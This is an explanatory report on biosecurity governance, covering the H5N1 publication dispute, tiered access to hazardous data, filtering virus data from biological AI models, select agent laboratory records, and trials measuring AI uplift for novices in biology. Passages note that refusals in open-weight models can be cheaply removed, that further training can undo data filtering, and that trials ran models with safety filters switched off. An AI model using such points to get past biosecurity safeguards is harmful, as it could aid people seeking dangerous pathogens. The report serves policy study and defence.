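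Journals have reason to be cautious in doubtful cases, because they can publish a withheld method later but cannot take back a published one. But people who track and treat diseases need much of the same information, and they work in laboratories and hospitals all over the world. Withholding the method may also be only a partial safeguard, because other scientists who learn that an experiment worked will know it is worth trying.

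### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier announced the results of his ferret experiments with H5N1 bird flu at a conference in Malta. He sent a paper on them to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka sent one on his team's similar work to *Nature*. According to *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department. The department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge, served on the board.

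In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal power over publication. But the health department agreed with the recommendation, and the government began working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

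Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to cut material from the papers, but only if the government created such a system.

In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers, to look for a quick solution. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security. Sharing the details selectively would have meant deciding who qualified, sending the information securely to laboratories in many countries and making sure the recipients kept it secret. The participants concluded that nobody could set this up in time. They also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details, since both teams had used common techniques. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University who wanted tighter control of such experiments, told Butler that many flu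 researchers had already seen the papers anyway.

The group preferred full publication after a delay. Flu researchers had an obvious interest in that outcome, and Fouchier and Kawaoka were both there to argue for it. But their practical objections were hard to answer because the government had no working system to offer.

### The board changes its mind

The NSABB met again at the end of March. By then the authors had revised their papers, and the board had received a classified security briefing and new data on the virus in nature. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

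The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would allow a reader to do. Most members thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that someone could misuse the paper in the near term. The two sides also disagreed, as other scientists had when debating the experiments, about how much the findings would help surveillance teams. The majority feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the US seemed to be withholding useful health information.

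Both groups wanted the government to create a secure way to share sensitive findings with selected scientists. Without one, the board had to choose between releasing the details to everyone and withholding them from people who might use them well. In April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary accepted the recommendation to publish. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

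No one is known to have misused the studies since, but that does not settle who was right, because few people had the skill to repeat the work and perhaps none of those who did wanted to cause harm. Ehrlich thinks the larger mistake came earlier, when NIH's infectious disease institute funded the studies without identifying the danger or planning how to communicate a surprising result. By the time her board saw the manuscripts, the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his in public.

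She also found that secrecy damaged the board. Leaks and mistaken reports spread, and members could not correct them without breaking confidentiality. She proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff, and limiting the role of any agency that had paid for the research under discussion. The review body that the July 2026 policy calls for would examine proposed projects rather than finished papers.

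### A Dutch export licence for a scientific paper

Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, so American approval was not enough. The Dutch health minister told parliament in a March 2012 letter that Fouchier needed an export licence to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). EU rules require a licence to export certain goods and technical knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that Dutch officials had no other legal way to assess the paper's risks.

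The rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that this argument was not entirely consistent, since Fouchier had elsewhere described the research as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence. He applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012, according to slides hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office.

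His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, which meant similar studies would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The judges held that Erasmus had no grounds for complaint because it had received the licence it asked for, and that the lower court should not have heard the case.

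The appeal court therefore never decided whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. Van der Bruggen said that most people involved assumed the requirement still applied, and that a scientist who wanted to challenge it would have to sue either before applying for a licence or after being refused one. He also pointed out that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although readers outside the EU could open it within minutes.

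Export law gave the Dutch government the legal power that the American board lacked, but it suited the problem poorly. The decision depended on whether information crossed a border, and officials applied the law only after the risky work was finished. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. In October 2014 the government declined, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

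### Tiered access through IBBIS

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and others about a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, but the most sensitive data and software went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization. An attempt at this kind of partial publication had failed in 2012. Before publishing, the team waited for screening providers to adopt improvements, much as computer security researchers keep a software flaw secret until there is a fix.

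Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers apply to IBBIS for the withheld material, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the most important software. Approved users sign an agreement suited to their request, including a promise not to disclose the material, before receiving anything.

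Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews. The company believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

The problem was easier than the one in 2012 because the authors had time to design a system before they published, and only a fairly small group of specialists needed the withheld files. In 2012, flu laboratories in many countries would have needed Fouchier's mutations quickly to look for them in birds. The IBBIS agreement may deter an approved user from leaking a file, but it cannot undo a leak. A private committee also decides who counts as a legitimate scientist, and Microsoft's description mentions no right of appeal for people the committee rejects.

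### Leaving virus data out of AI models

A biological AI model can reduce the need for some withheld information, because it learns patterns from data and applies them to cases that nobody has published. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that such models will still need large datasets, since scientists do not know the rules underlying much of biology. Developers can therefore limit what a model can do by choosing the data it learns from.

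Some AI developers have kept data about viruses out of their models' training. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA from across the living world, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins. They worried about making dangerous abilities widely available, but they had to guess which data mattered. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins told Axios that developers had no expert-backed guidance on the question (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

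Keeping dangerous biological information out of training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A user can often remove a filter or a trained refusal from such a model with little computing. Adding information that the model never learned usually takes more, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body.

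The evidence suggests that excluding data from training does limit a model as its developers release it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without the viral proteins, and that Evo 2 performed poorly on tests involving viruses that infect people. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute likewise found that filtering the training data of protein models weakened the targeted ability while leaving others largely intact.

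Further training may undo this limit, though. In 2025, some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and its predictions about them improved. The AI Security Institute also concluded that the effects of filtering do not necessarily survive further training. All these tests measured predictions on a computer, so they cannot show how much a model would help someone make a working virus. But they do suggest that one developer's decision to leave out data gives less protection when anyone can download that data. Leaving out data on human viruses also makes a model less useful to vaccine designers.

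### Five levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data before it reaches developers. More than 100 researchers had endorsed some form of data control after a 2025 meeting marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it. The levels are named after biosafety levels (BSLs), but the two scales are separate, so work in a BSL-3 laboratory does not automatically produce BDL-3 data.

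| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities, who log in with a physical security key |
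| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use, inside a secure computing system |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance, inside a secure system with the strictest checks |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to the computer that holds the data and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY in England already lets scientists study health records this way. A virus database would need an additional rule, because exporting a model trained on dangerous data can also release what it learned from that data. The proposal would stop users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous material.

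Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the detailed rules. A lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. They want the deadline and the appeal because researchers have waited months for NIH committees to decide on access to human genetic data, with little chance to contest a refusal. They would also apply the rules to privately funded scientists, whom the NIH Guidelines and the gain-of-function policies mostly do not cover. Including those scientists would require an act of Congress, so they suggest that NIH could start with its own grantees.

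The proposal has some of the weaknesses it is meant to correct. It criticizes earlier policies for asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, but its own levels depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. It expects the board to replace this standard with objective tests, such as named virus families and amounts of data, which would bring back some of the problems of a list.

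The levels are also based on the assumption that the most dangerous data records what a virus does, such as how well it binds to human cells, rather than just its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will grow and spread from sequences alone. If future models can do this generally, much of the dangerous information will be in BDL-1, under fairly light controls.

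### Outbreaks and poorer countries

Scientists share data openly so that others can check it, combine it and use it quickly, and speed matters most in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who generally admires the proposal, considers how it would have applied in January 2020. Scientists released the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to design vaccines. Much of that research might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4, and even the genome alone seems to fit BDL-1.

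Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". The Virginia researcher objects that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be, and an expert panel might not even have met. One answer would be to exempt newly discovered human viruses automatically and make officials justify any restriction. This would avoid the delay but would also release data on a dangerous virus when no vaccine existed.

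Restrictions could also be unfair to countries that supply virus samples. Under an agreement that WHO's members adopted in 2011, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic and in return receive some of the benefits, such as vaccines. In December 2011, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. A country that sent a virus abroad and then could not see the results would have less reason to send another.

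A secure computing system large enough to train AI models is expensive, and a small laboratory may have no recognized institution to vouch for it. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for a shared platform. In *Science*, supporters of the data levels wrote that biosecurity should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* makes fair access one of its two main principles. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to data and tools for users around the world. These promises will be easier to judge once a scientist in a country with few well-known laboratories has applied and found out how long approval takes.

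Supporters reply that the restrictions would affect only a "narrow band" of new data, and that data already public would stay public. In an article for NTI, Jaime Yassif argues that removing public data would probably be futile and could harm disease surveillance, but that most of the data future models need does not exist yet. That is a good reason to act early, and it answers the objection that the information is already public.

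The band of restricted data would include more of what virologists use than of what other biologists use. BDL-1 would cover new sequences from any virus that infects an animal, a plant or a fungus, so someone studying tomato diseases might have to register to download them. The burden at that level would be small if approval were quick. Yassif says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough, or whether governments would have to restrict other biological data as well.

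## What laboratory restrictions have prevented, missed and cost

Nobody has yet tried the proposed levels for pathogen data, but the US has licensed laboratories that hold select agents since 2003, and this has produced many refusals, accident reports and audits. These records cannot show directly how many thefts, infections or attacks the rules prevented, because nobody can observe the same laboratories operating without the rules. Some records give better evidence of prevention than others, and a few well-documented failures are more informative than years of statistics.

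### Refusals and suspensions

The Federal Select Agent Program suspended or revoked ten laboratories' registrations from 2003 through 2016, according to a 2017 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. About 300 institutions were registered in 2016. Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the ten cases as a sign that laboratories would otherwise take more risks. Three former CDC officials they interviewed thought licensing was very effective and said that some applicants never complete registration.

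The ten cases out of 300 are spread over fourteen years, and more than 400 facilities had registrations at the end of 2012, so the programme acted against only roughly one registration in 500 in an average year. It has used the power since then. In July 2019 it suspended the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly over how the institute decontaminated its wastewater. Records obtained by Judicial Watch, a conservative group that sues for government documents, include another suspension in February 2021.

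| What officials refused or stopped | Period | Number | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 2003–2016 | 10 | About 300 registered institutions in 2016 |
| People barred after an FBI check | 2024 | 18 | 4,210 approvals that year |
| Restricted experiments refused by CDC | 2006–2013 | 60 | 91 proposed |
| Restricted experiments refused by CDC | 2014–2021 | 8 | 20 proposed |

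A suspension shows that officials found a serious breach, but not that the breach would have led to an outbreak. Sometimes the harm has already happened, as in 2007, when the programme suspended Texas A&M University after a watchdog group used public records law to uncover a worker's *Brucella* infection. The university had failed to report the infection the year before. The case counts as one of the programme's enforcement successes, but its own reporting system had missed the infection. The number of suspensions also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look, so a year with none, such as 2024, could reflect good behaviour or lenient enforcement.

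The refused experiments are better evidence of prevention, because in each case a real team had a plan and wanted to carry it out. Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, in *Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, went through CDC's decisions from 2014 to 2021. Laboratories had sent in 113 requests, of which only 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment. CDC approved 12 and refused eight. All eight would have made a select agent resistant to a drug, and officials thought an escape would be so serious that even the strictest precautions could not justify the work. (Anderson-Samways and Acharya's figure of about ten prevented experiments comes from this review, so it leaves out the 60 that CDC refused in the previous eight years.)

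CDC refused some studies of drug resistance, but it let one team study monkeypox viruses resistant to tecovirimat, then an experimental drug, because it judged that testing a new treatment was worth the risk.

These refusals did not necessarily avert an epidemic, because the resistant microbe would also have had to escape or reach someone who wanted to use it. The teams involved had also asked for permission first. Smith and colleagues report that CDC referred four violations of the rules on restricted experiments for investigation between 2003 and 2013, and none from 2014 to 2021. They think laboratories have come to understand the rules better. That is plausible, but inspectors are also most likely to miss experiments that nobody declares.

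Some refusals are hard to classify as helpful or harmful. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2024 it turned down the only new request to exempt a weakened strain from its rules. The strain was an African swine fever virus that Vietnam already uses in a live vaccine for pigs. The refusal may have protected American farms or slowed work on a vaccine they might one day need.

### The anthrax letters

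The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, were the deadliest known misuse of a laboratory pathogen in the US. All the human cases involved the Ames strain, which scientists use in research. The FBI therefore focused on laboratories that held the strain, although the CDC's list of those laboratories was probably incomplete.

Officials investigating the anthrax letters first publicly identified Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, as a "person of interest". He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then the FBI had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick. Investigators linked rare genetic variants in the letters' spores to a flask in his care and found that he had spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory before the mailings. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors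 were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

No jury ever tested that conclusion, and other people had access to the flask. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In *Pathogen Security*, Morse (2015), who worked at CDC and had helped design the first select agent rules, writes only that the spores "presumably" came from a federal laboratory.

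If the FBI was right, the attacker was among the people most trusted to handle dangerous pathogens, and locked freezers do little to stop a scientist whose job is to grow what they contain. Ivins had no criminal convictions that would have barred him, so the records check that Congress introduced after the attacks would probably have cleared him. A panel of behavioural experts later read his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of the laboratory. His case is a good argument for the continuing staff assessments now required for Tier 1 agents, but one case cannot show how often such assessments would identify a dangerous person or how many harmless colleagues they would flag.

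Insider problems have continued. In April 2025 the health department halted research at an NIH laboratory at Fort Detrick that studies Ebola and similar viruses, citing the conduct of contract staff. According to press reports, one worker had damaged a colleague's protective equipment.

### Live anthrax shipped as dead

Laboratories often kill anthrax bacteria so that other researchers can use the remains, for instance to test detectors. The select agent rules do not cover dead bacteria, so the recipient does not need a licence. The arrangement is safe only if the sender can tell whether the bacteria are dead.

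In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had been shipping live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead. Over 12 years the laboratory, at an Army site in Utah called Dugway Proving Ground, had sent them to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world, GAO told Congress. Staff had irradiated the spores and then tested samples for survivors, but the radiation did not always kill every spore, and the test was not sensitive enough to detect those that were left. The mistake came to light when a company in Maryland grew live bacteria from its sample. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, though some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

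Dugway had a licence, trained staff and a written procedure, but the procedure was wrong. Every batch passed the test, so the records showed no problem. An inspector checking for compliance would have found that staff had followed the procedure.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found that the programme knew of ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which a laboratory had failed to kill a pathogen completely. GAO found another 11. The true total is unknown because the programme did not ask laboratories to identify such incidents on its reporting form. The Army's own investigation of Dugway produced 35 recommendations, and the Defense Department had made progress on them three years later, according to GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018).

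### Smallpox in a storage room

In July 2014, six vials of smallpox virus turned up on NIH's campus in a room belonging to an FDA laboratory. The FDA had taken over the laboratory from NIH in 1972, and the vials had apparently been left behind. For decades, without anyone in the government knowing, the US had been breaking the agreement that only two laboratories in the world would keep the virus.

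Auditors check an inventory by comparing the freezer with the list. They can discover that a listed vial is missing, but they have no reason to open a cardboard box in a room that isn't on the list. NIH found more undeclared material, including ricin and plague bacteria, only when it searched its other buildings. Such a thorough search is expensive and disruptive, but it may be the only way to find forgotten material.

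### A regulator that inspects its own department

If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, all of these failures happened in federal laboratories. The health and agriculture departments run both federal laboratories and the Federal Select Agent Program.

GAO noted in 2017 that one of the ten suspended or revoked registrations belonged to a federal laboratory. This is weak evidence of favourable treatment, because federal bodies held only about 13% of registrations in 2024, a share that had changed little since 2015. The record on fines and referrals is more worrying. No federal laboratory had ever paid a fine under the programme. The health department's inspector general had decided not to fine them, reasoning that the government would only be paying itself and that corrective plans work better. The programme had also referred some laboratories for investigation over pathogens that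 were not fully killed, but it did not refer the health department's own laboratories after two incidents in 2014. In 2017 the programme adopted written criteria for deciding which cases to refer.

Britain's regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, which runs no laboratories of this kind. It took over after the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, and became responsible for animal pathogens after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory site in 2007. An independent regulator would not have noticed the forgotten vials either, but it would have less reason to be lenient with the laboratory that lost them.

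### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The officer found people inside making pregnancy and COVID-19 tests, along with nearly 1,000 laboratory mice and refrigerators and freezers full of samples. The company, Prestige Biotech, had no permit to be there.

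CDC inspectors found containers labelled as holding at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and the microbes that cause tuberculosis and malaria, but none labelled as holding select agents. A congressional committee later criticized CDC for relying on the labels, and reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola". The city had destroyed the samples by then, so nobody can now determine what the unlabelled ones contained.

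Most troubling, little of what CDC recorded needed a federal licence. The select agent rules cover only specified agents and toxins, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains, and none of the pathogens that CDC recorded from the container labels was among them. Ebola virus is a select agent, so the company would have needed a registration if the freezer marked "Ebola" really held it. The NIH Guidelines did not apply to a private company without NIH funding. Canada's law, by contrast, would have required a licence for several of the agents. Prosecutors charged the man behind the company, Jia Bei Zhu, with selling misbranded tests and lying to the FDA. In 1995, prosecutors had likewise had to charge Larry Wayne Harris with fraud over his plague order.

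A city official found the laboratory because of a hose. No inspector was due to visit, and the programme's counts of refusals and suspensions could not have included a laboratory its staff had never heard of. In January 2026 police and FBI agents searched a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu and took more vials for testing.

### Losses, releases and thefts

Laboratories' own reports record far more incidents than the famous failures. The figures for 2004 to 2010 come from Morse, and those for 2018 come from an official report to Congress that Judicial Watch (2022) obtained.

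| Period | Losses | Releases | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 (seven years) | 88 | 639 | 0 |
| 2018 | 8 | 193 | 0 |
| 2024 | 9 | 273 | 0 |

Most of the reported losses were probably not real. Officials followed up the 88 reports from 2004 to 2010 and confirmed only one, a fungus shipment that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a courier's depot. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers in that period. The FBI found no link to crime in any of the eight losses from 2018.

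Reported releases have risen from about 90 a year to 273, even though far fewer institutions are now registered. Registered laboratories have not necessarily become more careless, since they sent in only 83 of the 2024 reports and unregistered laboratories sent in the rest. None of that year's releases made anyone ill. The rise could also be good news if staff have become more willing to admit mistakes.

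The absence of reported thefts does not rule out theft, because someone can take a little bacteria from a growing culture without removing a vial. If Ivins did send the anthrax letters, his laboratory would have had no missing vial to report.

The programme also says that no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of select agent work in a regulated laboratory since 2003. This is a good record, but it covers only regulated work. It excludes the death of Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, who died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain that the programme had exempted as harmless. He had an undiagnosed medical condition that may have made him unusually vulnerable.

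Outsiders cannot check much of this. GAO found that the programme did not disclose the laboratories' locations or the details of their violations, mainly for security reasons. Some laboratory staff told GAO that they wanted more information about one another's accidents to avoid repeating them. As of 2017, the programme had not analysed its inspection records to find which activities were riskiest.

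Evidence from outside the US is even thinner. In 2026 a possible death from plague in Russia revived fears of laboratory leaks, according to a BMJ article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Such suspicions may never be resolved if the country does not publish its records.

### Research output per dollar

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure how much the rules hindered research, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted published papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They excluded review articles and other papers that the laws would not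 have affected, and used federal databases to find how much funding each field had received.

More papers on the two select agents came out each year, and more institutions took part, but each paper cost much more. The work did not become concentrated in a few large centres, although many people had expected it to.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
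|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarize this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, and the select agent rules cannot explain that. If whatever raised the cost of *Klebsiella* research affected anthrax and Ebola research equally, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola.

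Even this remainder may have other causes. Congress put billions of dollars into biodefence after the letters, and a field that suddenly gets much more money will not produce proportionally more papers straight away. Much of the money was for developing vaccines and drugs, which a count of papers largely misses. Morse adds that the study did not adjust for the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal experiments at BSL-3 and BSL-4. *Klebsiella* does not normally need such containment, so the comparison cannot separate the cost of security rules from the cost of working safely with a more dangerous microbe. Morse had a stake in defending rules he helped to write, but these are fair objections.

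The results on foreign collaboration are also puzzling. Joint papers by US and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They declined for anthrax, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least. One of the researchers, Elizabeth Casman, nonetheless said the laws had inhibited international work, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

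The study therefore supports the claim that select agent research became less efficient after 2002. The rules probably explain some of that decline, but the study can't show how much.

### Delays, lost collections and people leaving

Interviews show more clearly where the time went. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that she had waited about a month for access to a BSL-4 laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training at BSL-3. Her team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, and the sample was still in Germany. The Army has its own rules on top of the national ones, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter delays.

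In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades. Casman heard of grants paying for cameras, guards and walls. She thought the paperwork was the easiest thing to fix, since researchers had to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory.

The regulator itself caused some of the delay. Laboratories told GAO that simple changes to a registration took weeks or months, and major ones, such as adding laboratory space, could take a year or more. One laboratory lost a grant while it waited. CDC's inspection reports took up to 224 working days in 2016, and 27% missed the 30-day target. Reports have since become faster, averaging 19 working days in 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

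Some scientists destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them under the new rules. The programme tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, but nobody seems to have counted what was lost. Fear of the pathogens may have done as much damage as the law. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, before Congress had passed the new restrictions, after the FBI raised no objection. Some scientists later said the old strains might have helped investigators trace the anthrax letters.

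At least two prominent researchers publicly gave up select agent work. Dias and colleagues found that turnover among authors rose in the two select agent fields but not among *Klebsiella* researchers. Many people who joined the select agent fields after 2002 did not stay. Some may have been graduate students who left because they had finished their degrees, rather than because of the paperwork.

Institutions have left too, with 105 giving up their registrations between 2015 and 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. The public lost something if a laboratory gave up useful work because of the burden, but is probably safer if the laboratory was storing anthrax bacteria that nobody used.

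The National Academies have warned that the rules may hold back research that would protect people from these agents. Researchers also worry, with some reason, that an honest mistake could damage their careers. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing and was soon arrested. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of financial offences and of improperly shipping plague bacteria to Tanzania, and he went to prison for two years. Scientists who followed the case may have concluded that it is safer not to report a missing vial.

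Yet in a survey cited by Morse, 93.4% of investigators said that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. Researchers who had left the field because of the rules might have answered differently.

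## How AI companies limit biological capabilities to verified users

AI companies have begun to limit who can get a model's help with dangerous microbes, much as the select agent rules limit who can possess them. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain an experiment, plan it and suggest why it failed. Scientists used to need an experienced colleague for much of this. Restricting this help makes biologists' work harder, so the case for restrictions depends on how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already find online.

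### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a BSL-2 laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers trained them in safety but not in technique, and gave them goals without instructions. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

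Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the results are compatible with AI either dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did make more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In cell culture, a routine skill in biology, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74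 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see procedures done as much as read about them. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and the AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

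The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. But it tested only beginners, and a trained biologist who already has the manual skills might gain much more from good advice.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could work out on a computer, without laboratory work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

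Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had experts' scores for four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. That comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

Models alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. The safeguards of the time did not seem to hinder participants much, since about 90% reported little difficulty obtaining information relevant to dual-use work.

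One group in the study had only ten people, everyone knew whether they were using AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The effect is large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it.

The two results are consistent if AI is much better at supplying knowledge than manual skill. It is unclear how long that difference will last. In September 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, cites a source who said the company wants its Claude models to direct robots that run experiments with little human intervention. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said this kind of automation was at a very early stage. If it becomes reliable and widely available, a lack of manual skill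 will be less of an obstacle to anyone with access to such a laboratory.

### What the companies found in newer models

Both studies used models from 2025, so the main evidence on later models is what their developers report, often in a system card. This is a document on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that Claude 4 notably helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. This contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

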